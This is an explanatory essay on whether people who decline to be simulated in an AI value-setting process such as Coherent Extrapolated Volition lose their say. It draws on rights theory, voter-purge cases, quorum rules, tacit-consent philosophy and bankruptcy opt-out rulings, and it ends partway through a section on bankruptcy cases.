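# Whether declining to take part forfeits a say in a binding collective decision

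## How could refusing to be simulated leave someone out of a decision that binds them?

AI alignment is the study of how to give AI systems the right goals. Much of this research concerns one system serving one user. The problem is harder when a single powerful system will shape everyone's life, because people disagree about what it should aim at and nobody has an obvious right to choose for the rest. A few researchers have proposed simulating many people on computers, working out what the simulated people would want, combining the answers, and having the AI pursue the combination. This is one kind of *value-setting process*, which is any method of turning input from or about many people into an AI's goals.

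Some people will not want anyone to build a model of their mind. A *refuser* is a person who declines to be simulated in a value-setting process but will be bound by its result anyway. Refusers could lose more than they intend, because their views would have reached the decision through the model. Without it, they may have no *say*, meaning a standing chance to affect a collective decision by one's own input. A citizen who skips an election keeps their say, since they are still on the register and can vote next time, but a process that fixes the goals of a very powerful AI may run only once.

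### How coherent extrapolated volition works

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the institute that published it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's "volition" from the choice they announce. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would ask for under better conditions, and the answer may differ from their present opinions much more than it does in Fred's case.

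CEV does this for the whole species, in roughly four steps.

The AI begins by modelling people's minds. When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a "detailed model of each individual mind", as detailed as the later steps require. The AI might build this model from a complete readout of a person's brain state, or from something more approximate.

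The AI then works out how each modelled person would develop if they learned facts they lacked, thought faster, became more like the person they wished to be, and grew up further in the company of everyone else. Yudkowsky described the ideal behind this step as a series of upgrades to your actual mind, in which someone inserts new knowledge, has you think for a year, or checks what you believe after another fifty years of growing up. The AI only approximates this. It also tracks how uncertain each forecast is, noting where a person's future wishes are unpredictable, contradict one another, or would be incomprehensible to the present-day person.

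The next step is to find strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, which Yudkowsky calls "coherence". The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It also takes less agreement to block an outcome than to bring about a specific one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example. If nearly all extrapolated humans wanted not to be turned into paperclips but did not agree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene on toppings.

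Finally the AI acts on whatever agreement it has found, and its actions reach everyone. They may include replacing the whole procedure, because Yudkowsky offers CEV as a starting point from which humanity's extrapolated wishes could design something else, such as a constitution or a different kind of AI. (He had second thoughts about the weighing rules while writing. The same paper demotes them to rules that might suit a good future society but might not belong in the starting procedure, where a built-in habit of compromise could be hard to remove.)

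### A cheaper version, and present practice

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a simulated form of deliberative democracy that programmers could build with language models (Leike, 2023, *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the Korean version of "A proposal for importing society's values"). In deliberative democracy, small groups of ordinary people study a contested question and argue their way to a decision. Developers would collect questions about how an AI should behave, record people of varied backgrounds deliberating on them, and train a model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. For any new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds would hold the debate, and a voting rule or a search for compromise would turn it into an answer. Leike wanted an inexpensive approximation for the millions of small questions that no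 human assembly has time for, not a replacement for human decisions on important ones. He saw it as a concrete step towards CEV, and he conceded that most people would never take part.

Both schemes remain proposals, and no one has yet had to decide whether to let a company simulate them for such a purpose. The companies that make today's leading models write the models' values themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) introduced the latest version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, which now groups the guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users give directions within those boundaries. Anthropic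 sets out the values of its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*, which it treats as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be.

### What the CEV texts provide for refusers

Neither the 2004 paper nor the Arbital page contains a rule for an individual who refuses. A few passages come near.

Two of these provisions concern humanity as a whole. If the AI learned to predict people and then predicted that humans would not want a soulless machine predicting them, Yudkowsky expects the attempt to fail visibly and do no harm. He also describes a provision under which the system replaces itself with something else or shuts down if our extrapolated volitions reject the idea of anyone carrying them out. A minority of objectors could trigger either provision only if its objection prevailed in the combined result. The AI also discovers the objection by extrapolating people, so it has already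 modeled them by the time it learns that they did not want it to.

Yudkowsky is talking about the AI's builders when he tells a reader who worries that CEV could coerce minorities, "You can refuse to participate", though out of context the sentence looks like an opt-out. A few pages earlier in the paper, he denies programmers the right to steer the AI but claims for himself, as a programmer, the right to stop work or switch it off before it becomes irrevocable, and he gives no matching right to the people whose minds the AI models.

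The procedure lets a person disown part of themselves, since it determines whether Fred wants a particular desire to count towards his volition before it determines what he wants done. But it does this by consulting a model of Fred, which doesn't help him if he objects to being modelled. Yudkowsky is stricter about dealings between humans. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, that settles it, and nobody should claim to be following the friend's true will over his protest. He exempts the AI from this restraint because, in his view, a machine of that kind calls for different precautions.

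Arbital explicitly includes every living human in the starting group, even small children and members of tribes who have never heard of AI. If the first result is too horrible, a second attempt discards the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would, given unchecked power, override everyone else. This filter depends on how a person would treat others, not on whether they cooperated with the modelling. If extrapolated people worry about the check that the project's contributors will run on the result, the AI deletes that worry and carries on, so that it cannot influence the outcome. This worry is narrower than a refuser's, but it gives some idea of how the design handles reluctance.

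Read literally, CEV would model everyone, with or without their permission. Someone who objected would still have a kind of vote, but their objection wouldn't stop them from being modeled. People could be excluded for refusing only if the builders changed the proposal to require consent. Neither text covers what the builders should then do about the people who refused.

Refusing might also change little. Yudkowsky suspected that most individual detail might not affect the result, and that crude guesses about modern people, made from very little information, could get some of the answer right. He said he would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a role, but he did not think CEV needed them. On that view, the AI estimates what a population would want, much as a pollster does, and can leave out a few people with little effect. Leike's scheme is closer to this view because a refuser,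 like nearly everyone else, would be represented, if at all, by a model conditioned on somebody else's life story.

### Why a person might refuse

Someone might refuse to be simulated out of fear for the simulation itself. A model detailed enough to predict a person might be conscious, and running it could create someone who suffers, or who ceases to exist when the program ends. Yudkowsky listed this among the questions people frequently asked him and left it partly open, which would give little reassurance to a person who took the risk seriously. He thought a ban on conscious simulations might limit how well the AI could predict any individual but still allow statements about the species, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He also worried that the ban could bias the results on certain moral questions, including what counts as a conscious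 simulation.

Privacy is a more familiar reason to refuse. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It uses this in Fred's favour, since a better Fred would disown the hatred, but an AI that can do this has access to things Fred has hidden from himself. The background texts in Leike's scheme are far less intrusive, but they still cover upbringing, politics and formative experiences, and Leike noted in passing that not everyone is comfortable sharing their opinions publicly.

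Others may accept the idea but distrust the people carrying it out. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' choice of starting point could greatly affect where humanity ends up. The safeguard on the Arbital page would accept or reject everyone else's result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, which might not reassure an outsider. Leike counted it as a warning sign that his plan used technology to solve a social problem that technology had caused, and he expected scepticism from people with little technical background.

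Other people reject the whole enterprise. They may believe that no machine should have such power, or that a computer cannot speak for a human mind, and they may see taking part as lending support. Some will be indifferent and won't read the invitation.

These people have little in common except that no model of them exists. Someone who dreads creating a conscious copy may care intensely about the result and would gladly fill in a ballot. An opponent of the project has a definite view, which is that the AI should do nothing. An indifferent person has expressed no view but might form one quickly once the AI starts to act. Builders cannot tell these people apart if all they have is an unreturned consent form.

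### A hundred people, twenty of whom refuse

Suppose a value-setting process will bind 100 people, of whom 80 agree to be simulated and 20 refuse. For simplicity, suppose also that the process puts one yes-or-no proposal to a majority vote, and the 80 simulations split 48 to 32 in favour. The builders could treat the 20 who refused in several ways.

| What the builders do with the 20 | For | Against |
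| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 48 | 32 |
| Count them as supporters | 68 | 32 |
| Count them as opponents | 48 | 52 |
| Guess their views, with *x* of them in favour | 48 + *x* | 52 − *x* |
| Ask them another way, with *y* of them in favour | 48 + *y* | 52 − *y* |

Guessing might mean extrapolating from similar people among the 80, or using an *AI proxy*, a model built to state or vote a particular person's preferences. The builders could assemble a proxy from public records without the refuser's help. Asking another way might mean a paper ballot or an interview.

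The proposal passes if the builders drop the refusers and fails if they count them as opponents. If the builders guess the refusers' views or ask for them, it passes when at least three of the 20 are in favour. The 80 simulated votes are the same in every case, so the rule for refusers alone decides the outcome.

The effect could be larger under the weighing that Yudkowsky first described. If a clear and strong objection from 10% of people can outweigh a vague preference of 60%, then 20 determined objectors out of 100 could block a lot, and dropping them removes the block. Pollsters can estimate a population's views when the missing people resemble the rest, but refusers probably do not. If the people who stay away are those who believe that simulations can be conscious, the process will underrepresent that view when it decides how the AI should treat simulated minds.

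Four terms could describe the position of the 20 if the builders drop them. *Abstention* is not casting a vote one has a right to cast. *Waiver* is giving up a right knowingly and on purpose. *Forfeiture* is losing a right because of something one did or failed to do, whether or not one meant to give it up. *Disenfranchisement* is depriving people of a say they have a right to.

A refuser who signs and understands a statement that they want no part in the decision has waived their say. One who ignores a letter, under a rule that silence ends the right to a say, has forfeited that right if the rule is fair. If the rule is unfair, the builders have disenfranchised them. Even if all 20 refusers did the same thing by leaving a box unticked, the correct term would depend on what the builders had told them and what they were entitled to in the first place.

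## Does leaving a vote unused give it up?

A builder who drops the 20 refusers might compare them to people who stay home on election day. Those people can't complain that officials left them out of the count, because they cast no ballots, but they keep the right to vote. Whether the refusers keep anything comparable depends on what a right to vote consists of.

### The parts of a right to vote

The political philosopher Ben Saunders addressed this question in a 2018 argument against compulsory voting. He relied on the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who pointed out in 1913 that people use the word "right" for several different relations between two parties.

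| Relation | Meaning | Everyday example | Example in voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Someone else owes you a duty | A lender has a claim to repayment, because the borrower has a duty to repay | The state must give you a reasonable opportunity to vote |
| Privilege | You have no duty to refrain from something | You may play loud music, as far as your flatmate is concerned, if she has agreed to it | You wrong nobody by voting |
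| Power | You can change somebody's claims or privileges | By making a promise, you give another person a claim on you | By voting, citizens change who holds office and what the law requires |
| Immunity | Someone else lacks the power to change your claims or privileges | A person who has made you a promise cannot release himself from it | Your employer cannot take away your vote |

Each relation holds between particular people. If the flatmate agrees to the music and the neighbour does not, the person playing it doesn't wrong the flatmate but still owes the neighbour quiet. Claims and privileges determine what people must or may do, while powers and immunities determine who can change that. Saunders thinks the political scientist Lisa Hill, one of his opponents, confuses these two levels when she uses the right to drive as an example of a power. A licensed driver has a privilege, which the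 official who issued the licence had the power to grant by lifting the driver's duty to keep off the road.

The right to vote includes all four relations, and staying at home leaves all of them in place. The state still owes the non-voter a polling station next time, and their employer still cannot strike them off the register. To tell whether refusers lost their say, we therefore need to know who had the power to end it and whether that person used it. The builders may not have had that power. If the refusers had it, they would need to have done something that counted as using it.

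### Leaving a right unused, waiving it and inverting it

Saunders gives the example of someone who says nothing at a meeting. They haven't used their right to speak, but they haven't waived it, even for that meeting. They can still speak on the next item.

Waiving a right takes more than not using it. A lender who doesn't ask for the money this month can still ask next month, but one who tells the borrower to forget about the debt has ended the claim. Even then, the lender doesn't gain an inverted right, meaning a right to the opposite of the original one. That would be a right *not* to be repaid, and the borrower would wrong the lender by paying. Similarly, a boxer who steps into the ring permits his opponent to hit him but doesn't oblige his opponent to do so.

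Some non-voters wouldn't mind losing the right to vote, while others would mind very much but don't want to use it this time. An unused ballot looks the same in either case, so officials can't infer from it that someone has given up the right.

Refusers are in a slightly different position from the person at the meeting. They do assert a kind of inverted right, but it is a right not to have their minds modelled, not a right concerning the decision. Saunders allows that some familiar rights include their opposites. For example, a right to free speech may include a right to stay silent, and freedom of association may include a right to avoid particular people. He thinks this happens when the same values support both, and that the opposite right always needs its own reasons. A refuser can give such reasons against being modelled, such as privacy or fear for the simulation, but none of them is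 a reason for having no influence over the AI's goals. People can refuse to be modelled and still have influence only if there is another way to contribute, and the builders made simulation the only way.

### The dispute over a right not to vote

Hill and the legal scholar Heather Lardy reject the idea that citizens have a right not to vote. Some defenders of this right argue that a right to do anything must include a right not to do it. Saunders agrees with his opponents that this argument fails. If it worked, the right to life would also be a right to death. Hill's example is that a right to be free from assault does not include a right not to be free from assault.

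He thinks the rest of the dispute depends on an ambiguity in "a right not to vote". It could be a privilege, meaning that a citizen who stays at home breaches no duty, or a claim, meaning that other people must not force the citizen to vote. A person could have either without the other.

Hill argues that people have a duty to vote because keeping a democracy going takes work, and those who don't vote leave that work to their fellow citizens. She adds that a right not to vote couldn't be universal. Saunders replies that everyone can hold a right without everyone using it. He also thinks citizens might do their share by voting at every other election, by campaigning, or by watching politics closely enough to step in when something goes wrong. His main reply is that even if Hill is right about all of this, she has shown only that people ought to vote. People are sometimes entitled to be left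 alone while they do the wrong thing, so a duty to vote doesn't establish that the state may enforce it.

Lardy argues that non-voters risk domination by voters, and that a non-arbitrary law making them vote does not reduce their freedom. Saunders answers that even on Lardy's conception of freedom, such a law restricts people's choices and may need a justification. Defenders of compulsion also say that no one can be forced to vote under a secret ballot, since a person can attend and leave the paper blank. Saunders points out that Australian law does require a valid vote, whether or not it can be enforced. He finds it harder to see what democracy gains from a law that requires only attendance.

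Saunders doesn't claim to have proved that the right exists, which he thinks might take a complete theory of rights. But neither side's argument gives builders a reason to exclude refusers. On Saunders's view, refusers may stay out without penalty. If Hill is right and her argument carries over to value-setting, they ought to contribute, and perhaps someone should make them. Hill wants non-voters to come to the polling station, and excluding them would make permanent the absence she complains about.

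An older argument for a "right not to vote", made by a writer named Conant in *Scribner's Monthly* in 1871, does end in exclusion. Conant assumed that everyone with a right to vote had a duty to use it, so the only way to free people of the duty was to withhold the right. He concluded that women should not get the vote, so as to spare them the burden. Saunders rejects the assumption, since people have many rights that they are free not to use. A builder would be making much the same mistake by reasoning that refusers had asked to be left out of the process, and that respecting them therefore meant giving them no say.

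### What courts do with rights that people fail to use

American courts often have to decide what happens to a right that somebody didn't assert in time. The usual definitions come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Olano* (1993), an appeal by two directors of a savings and loan association who were tried over a kickback scheme. The trial judge proposed letting two alternate jurors sit in on deliberations, provided they took no part, although a federal rule required him to discharge them. When he last asked the defendants about it, one co-defendant's lawyer agreed and the others said nothing, and the judge assumed that lawyer spoke for everyone. The jury convicted both directors.

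Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, used "waiver" to mean giving up a right on purpose and "forfeiture" to mean failing to assert it in time. If a defendant waives a rule, a judge who departs from it has made no error. For example, someone who knowingly and voluntarily pleads guilty cannot complain later that there was no trial. If the defendant only forfeits the rule's protection, the departure is still an error. An appeal court may correct it if it was obvious and, normally, if it affected the outcome, but should do so only if it also seriously damaged the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. The two directors lost because they hadn't shown that the alternates influenced the jury.

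The Court added that the requirements for a valid waiver, including whether a person must make it personally, depend on the right. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied the distinction to silence, reasoning that a defendant who does nothing either to assert a right or to give it up has forfeited it rather than waived it.

By these definitions, an unreturned consent form is at most a forfeiture. Even a signed statement might not be a valid waiver, if a say in what governs everyone's life is a right that people cannot waive. (Saunders notes that his right not to vote is compatible with an unwaivable right to vote.) The analogy with criminal trials probably makes forfeiture look easier to justify than it would be here. Defendants are normally in court with a lawyer, while a refuser may never have opened the letter. Courts also have reasons to discourage defendants from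 holding back an objection until they see the verdict.

### How Ohio removed people who did not vote

People in Ohio used to lose their registration if they cast no ballot for four consecutive years. Under the state constitution, they ceased to be electors until they registered again (Gaughan, 2019, *Notice, Due Process, and Voter Registration Purges*). Other states also removed people for not voting, some without notice. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 barred states from removing people because they had failed to vote, but also required reasonable efforts to remove those who had died or moved away. A 2002 amendment specified that states may not remove anyone "solely by reason of a failure to vote".

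Under a procedure Ohio adopted in 1994, officials sent a prepaid return card to any registered voter who had gone two years without activity such as voting, signing a petition or updating an address with a state agency. The card asked them to confirm their address. A person who returned it or voted stayed on the roll. If someone did neither and remained inactive for four more years, a period covering two federal general elections, the state cancelled their registration.

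Howe's *Opinion analysis* describes how this happened to Larry Harmon, a Navy veteran who had lived in the same place for more than 16 years. He didn't vote in 2009 or 2010, and he didn't remember receiving the card that officials sent him in 2011. When he went to vote in 2015, he found that he was no longer registered. He sued with civil rights groups, including the A. Philip Randolph Institute, and the case became *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018).

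The Supreme Court ruled for Ohio by five votes to four. Justice Alito read the federal ban as covering only removals based solely on non-voting. Ohio removed people who had failed both to vote and to answer a card, and federal law expressly provided for removal on that combination. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought Congress had barred states from using non-voting to start the removal process. He also argued that Ohio's method was not a reasonable way to find people who had moved. In 2012 the state sent out about 1.5 million cards. Some 60,000 people replied that they had moved and 235,000 that they had not, while more than a million, about 13% of Ohio's voting population, didn't reply. Roughly 4% of Americans move out of their county in a year, so Breyer concluded that most of the people who didn't reply had not moved and had ignored the card. Alito called this a disagreement with Congress's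 policy, which it was not the Court's job to settle.

Gaughan sides with Alito on the law. He argues that it would be odd for Congress to let officials cancel a registration partly because of non-voting but forbid them to send a card for that reason. He still thinks the procedure is bad policy, since a single card is easy to throw out with the junk mail. Some groups may also be more likely than others to ignore the card. In a separate dissent, Justice Sotomayor cited figures showing that 10% of voters in mostly African-American neighbourhoods of downtown Cincinnati had lost their registration because of inactivity, compared with 4% in a mostly white suburb.

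*Husted* gives very little support to builders who would drop people for not responding. Ohio treated the silence of people who stopped voting as evidence that they had moved away and were no longer entitled to vote there, not as a reason they deserved to lose the vote or a sign that they had given it up. That inference might be weak, as Breyer thought, but nobody could draw it about refusers, who will live under the AI wherever they go. Without it, the only ground for removing them is that they did not take part, which federal law forbids as a sole ground for removing voters. The judgment is also narrow, because the justices were interpreting a statute. They did not decide whether the Constitution would let a state cancel registrations for non-voting alone, and Gaughan suggests that future plaintiffs should argue that removal without adequate notice violates due process.

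Ohio also let people it had removed register again, but it had no same-day registration, so anyone who discovered their removal at the polling station missed that election. Demos, which represented the challengers, reports on its case page *Ohio A. Philip Randolph Institute v. LaRose* that a later settlement kept in place a final notice 30 days before removal, which gives people a chance to correct their registrations.

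### When there is no next time

Abstaining is mostly harmless because elections are repeated. Someone who stays silent at a meeting can speak on the next item, and a lender who waits can ask for the money later. Saunders's replies to Hill also depend on repetition. If there is only one vote, nobody can do a fair share by voting every other time, and a citizen who is ready to step in when things go wrong has no later chance to do so.

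If the process for setting an AI's values runs only once, someone who leaves their say unused has no later chance to use it. They are then in the same practical position as someone who never had a say, because neither affects the AI's goals then or later.

Builders could answer that the participants are no better off, because everyone had the same single chance and nobody has a say once the goals are fixed. I don't think someone has a strong complaint if they read and understood the invitation, could have replied without much trouble, and didn't bother. The answer works less well for someone who could have used the chance only by accepting the simulation they objected to, and hardly at all for someone who never heard of the invitation.

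So whether builders can say that refusers merely abstained depends on how good their one chance to take part was. Ohio allowed six years and sent a card, and still couldn't tell voters who had moved from those who had ignored their post. An American appeal court can correct a forfeited error if it was serious enough, but builders who fix an AI's goals irrevocably can't make corrections later. They could instead keep the result provisional for some years and let refusers join late, so that leaving a say unused would again not mean losing it.

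### What staying out does to the result

Staying out also affects the decision, and the direction of the effect depends on how the organisers count. If 20 of the same 100 people refuse to take part, the other 80 might split between two options, with 44 for option A and 36 for option B.

Suppose 80 out of 100 people vote between two options, and option A gets 44 votes, or 55%. A wins if the rule requires a majority of the votes cast. If it requires a majority of all 100 people, neither option wins, because that takes 51 votes. A turnout quorum is the minimum number of people who must take part for the vote to be valid. A quorum of 50 would not change either result, but a quorum of 85 would void the vote.

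If the refusers had been able to vote in a way they found acceptable, and had split 4 for A and 16 for B, the totals would have been 48 for A and 52 for B.

| Rule | The 20 stay out | The 20 vote, 4 for A and 16 for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of votes cast | A wins, 44 to 36 | B wins, 52 to 48 |
| Majority of all 100 | Neither option wins | B wins with 52 |
| Quorum of 50, then a majority of votes cast | A wins, 44 to 36 | B wins, 52 to 48 |
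| Quorum of 85, then a majority of votes cast | The vote is void | B wins, 52 to 48 |

If the refusers resembled the participants, about 11 of them would prefer A, and their absence would not change the result under a majority of votes cast. At least 15 of the 20 would have to prefer B to overturn A's lead of eight. A split that lopsided is not implausible if the choice between A and B is related to their reasons for refusing.

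If neither option wins, or the vote is void, the outcome depends on the fallback. Suppose A is a new set of goals for the AI and B is to leave the AI as it is. Under the majority-of-all rule, if A fails, the AI stays as it is, which is what B's supporters wanted. Each person who refused to vote has then in effect voted for B, including the four who prefer A.

The quorum of 85 also means that B's supporters can make A win by voting. If all 20 stay out, the vote is void. If five of B's 16 sympathisers vote, turnout reaches exactly 85 and A wins by 44 to 41. A also wins if six or seven of them vote, and eight would produce a tie. Unless at least nine are going to vote, B's supporters do better by staying away.

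Institutions also differ in how they treat abstentions. In the Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers vote, an abstention has the effect of a yes when the decision requires unanimity and of a no when it requires a qualified majority. The Italian Senate treated abstentions as votes against until it changed its rules in 2017.

The National Mediation Board (2010), which runs union elections at American railways and airlines, switched between two of the rules in the table. Under its old rule, as JD Supra (2010) summarises it, a union needed votes from a majority of the entire craft or class of workers. The new rule required only a majority of the valid ballots cast. The Board also added a "No" option to the ballot from July 2010. Without one, workers who opposed having a union could only withhold their vote, so they couldn't be distinguished from colleagues who had no opinion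 or had lost the form. If 44 out of 100 workers supported the union, 36 opposed it and 20 didn't respond, the union would have lost under the old rule and won under the new one.

The Board changed the rule to measure employees' wishes more reliably and give them clearer choices. According to the National Mediation Board's announcement, a majority of the three members approved the change, with the chairman, Elizabeth Dougherty, dissenting. The old rule had some merit, since under the new one 44 people can bind 100. But the old rule prevented this by counting everyone who didn't vote as opposed, whatever their reason for not voting.

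In June 2025, Italians voted on five proposals to repeal parts of existing laws, four on labour and one on citizenship. The citizenship proposal would have let adults from outside the EU apply for citizenship after five years of residence instead of ten, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship*. The results would count only if more than half of eligible voters took part. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's allies asked their supporters to boycott the vote, and Meloni went to a polling station in Rome but cast no ballot, according to Africanews' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout* (2025).

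Turnout was 30.6%, so all five proposals failed. *No quorum in referendum yet strong “Yes” vote* (Italy News, 2025) reports that between 87% and 89% of those who voted said yes on three of the labour questions. That is about 27% of the electorate. Under a majority of votes cast, the same ballots would have carried those three proposals easily, though opponents would then have had a reason to turn up. To win by voting, opponents would have needed more than 27% of the electorate. Staying at home was much easier, because everyone who never votes then counted on their side. It was also safer, because if between roughly 23% and 27% of the electorate had voted no, they would have met the quorum and still lost, like the five to seven B supporters in the example.

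Shelton's *Italy* (2025) reports that Meloni claimed to be the clear winner. But the 69% who stayed away included people following the boycott, people bored by labour law and people who were ill, and no one knows in what proportions. Whether anyone may treat such silence as agreement is a question about consent. The count shows only that the boycott worked, and it worked because the people who stayed at home were still on the electoral roll.

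This matters for the 20 refusers. Builders who drop them will probably take them off the list, and every threshold depends on how many names are on it. With 80 names instead of 100, a majority of everyone falls from 51 to 41, and A passes with its 44 votes. A quorum of 85% falls from 85 people to 68, and the 80 participants meet it. Under either rule, refusers could have helped to stop A by doing nothing, but only if they had stayed on the list.

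## Does refusing to take part count as consent to the result?

When the Italian referendum failed, everyone who had stayed at home counted towards the winning side, whatever their reasons. Builders might go further and argue that the 20 people who declined the chance to take part have agreed to whatever the other 80 decide.

If refusing to take part counted as consent, leaving the refusers out might wrong nobody. Consent makes many otherwise wrong acts acceptable, such as operating on a patient. The refusers never said yes, so the builders would have to rely on *tacit consent*, which people give by silence or inaction when everyone understands these as agreement.

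### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the builders' case might run like this:

1. The builders gave everyone a fair chance to take part.
2. The refuser knew about the chance, and knew that the result would apply to everyone.
3. The refuser did not take part.
4. Anyone who knowingly passes up a fair chance to influence a decision accepts the result.
5. Anyone who accepts a result has no complaint about how other people reached it.
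6. So the refuser has no complaint about the builders leaving them out.

The claims about what the builders offered and what the refuser knew are factual and will be true of only some refusers. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether staying out amounts to accepting. The claim about complaints gets less attention but is also doubtful, because someone can accept a job and still object that the interviewers asked her an illegal question.

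### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

John Locke gave the classic account of tacit consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that nobody is naturally subject to a government, so its authority over a person must come from that person's consent. Some people consent expressly, by declaring their allegiance, and Locke thought this bound them for good. Most people never do so, but Locke argued that they consent tacitly by enjoying what the government protects, whether they own land, lodge somewhere for a week or merely travel on the highway. He thought they must obey the laws for as long as they enjoy that protection.

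This is not enough to support the builders' case, because Locke's test doesn't depend on whether someone turned down an invitation. Refusers and participants will live in the same world and enjoy the same benefits from the AI. If that is tacit consent, the 20 and the 80 have given it equally.

David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared treating the peasant's staying as consent to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Hume thought that people can give implied consent only when they believe the matter depends on their choice.

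A worldwide AI would put everyone in the position of Hume's passenger, who can't leave the ship without drowning, so remaining on Earth doesn't show that a refuser consents. The builders could answer that they rely instead on the refuser having declined a specific offer, which is closer to everyday cases where silence does commit people to something.

### When silence does count

The American philosopher A. John Simmons described such a case in a 1976 article. A company chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is mandatory. When the chairman asks for objections, nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have tacitly consented, even if some of them privately dislike the new time. He distinguishes an attitude of approval from consent, which he treats as an act that gives someone else a right to do what only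 the consenter was free to do before.

Silence often means nothing, so Simmons set five conditions, which the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists:

1. It must be perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person must be aware of this.
2. There must be a definite and reasonable period for objections, and the person must know how to object.
3. The person must know when that period ends.
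4. The means of objecting must be reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Simmons concluded that very few citizens have consented to their governments, expressly or tacitly, and that consent therefore can't explain why people in general have a duty to obey.

Refusing to be simulated meets the awareness condition only if the invitation states plainly that declining means accepting the AI's future goals. Otherwise, people who decline have no reason to think they are being asked to accept those goals. People who never opened the invitation fail the condition whatever it said.

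Builders could meet the two conditions about timing by printing a reasonable deadline on the form. It is less clear what a person would be objecting to. The chairman proposed a meeting at a particular hour, whereas the builders would be asking people to accept goals that do not exist yet and that even the builders cannot predict.

How easy it is to object depends on what the builders will accept. If they listen only to simulations, a person who wants to oppose the AI's goals must first let them build one. Simmons imagined a chairman who tells his board that members may object only by cutting off an arm. If the board stays silent, it obviously hasn't agreed to anything. A person who refuses to be simulated because the simulation might be conscious and might suffer is in a milder version of that position. Accepting written objections would solve the problem, provided that the builders took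 them into account.

It is harder to judge whether objecting would be extremely harmful. If objectors lose only their say, each loses a tiny influence over the result, which may not be an extreme harm. The loss is much larger for a group who share a view that most of the remaining participants don't hold.

A careful builder could therefore get tacit consent from some people by using a separate form with a clear warning and an easy way to object. A process in which simulation is the only way to take part does not meet the conditions for tacit consent.

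### People who say no and people who say nothing

A board member's silence can count as agreement only because the member could have spoken. If the chairman asks for objections and a member answers "Yes, I object", that member has not consented, even if the chairman goes ahead.

Many refusers will have returned the form with "no" on it, which turns down the simulation but doesn't show whether they accept the result. The tacit consent argument then applies at most to people who never replied, and it fails for those among them who never saw the invitation or did not understand it. The small group who read the warning, could easily have objected, and didn't bother have probably consented. This is awkward for the builders, because the argument covers indifferent people but does not cover the determined opponents whose absence is most likely to change the result.

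Terence Rajivan Edward would count slightly more people as consenting than Simmons, who thought it absurd that anyone could consent without intending to. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward imagines a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement. It would not sound strange if his colleagues later told him that he consented by not objecting and now has to turn up. Edward suggests that a person must be responsible for giving the sign of consent but need not intend to give it. The daydreamer is responsible because he could have paid attention.

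By that standard, someone who threw the builders' letter away unread might have consented by carelessness. But Edward also points out that board members may have agreed, when they joined, that silence would count in this way, whereas refusers have not joined anything. He also allows that unintentional consent might bind people to attend a meeting without creating a duty to obey a government. Submitting for life to an AI's goals is much more like obeying a government than attending a meeting.

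### What bankruptcy courts make of an unticked box

American judges disagree about almost the same question. A company that cannot pay its debts may file under chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it stay in business while it negotiates a plan with its creditors, the people it owes money. A confirmed plan cancels the company's old debts, even those owed to creditors who opposed the plan. Many plans have also included a third-party release, which protects other people, such as the company's owners and directors, from being sued by the creditors.

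*Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) concerned the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, whose plan would have shielded its owners, the Sackler family. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Code does not authorise such a release without the consent of the people whose claims it would end, according to SCOTUSblog's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* The justices made an exception for asbestos cases and declined to say what counts as consent. Many companies send creditors a form with a box to tick to opt out of the release, and treat everyone who leaves it blank as having agreed.

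| Case | Date | Can failing to opt out be consent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOL, bankruptcy court | May 2025 | Yes |
| GOL, on appeal to the district court | December 2025 | No, apart from rare exceptions |
| Azul | January 2026 | Yes, for creditors who returned a ballot |
| Container Store | February 2026 | Yes, with safeguards, but not for creditors who receive nothing and cannot vote |
| Diocese of Buffalo | February 2026 | No |
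| Pat McGrath Cosmetics | April 2026 | Yes, with clear notice, but not for creditors who rejected the plan |

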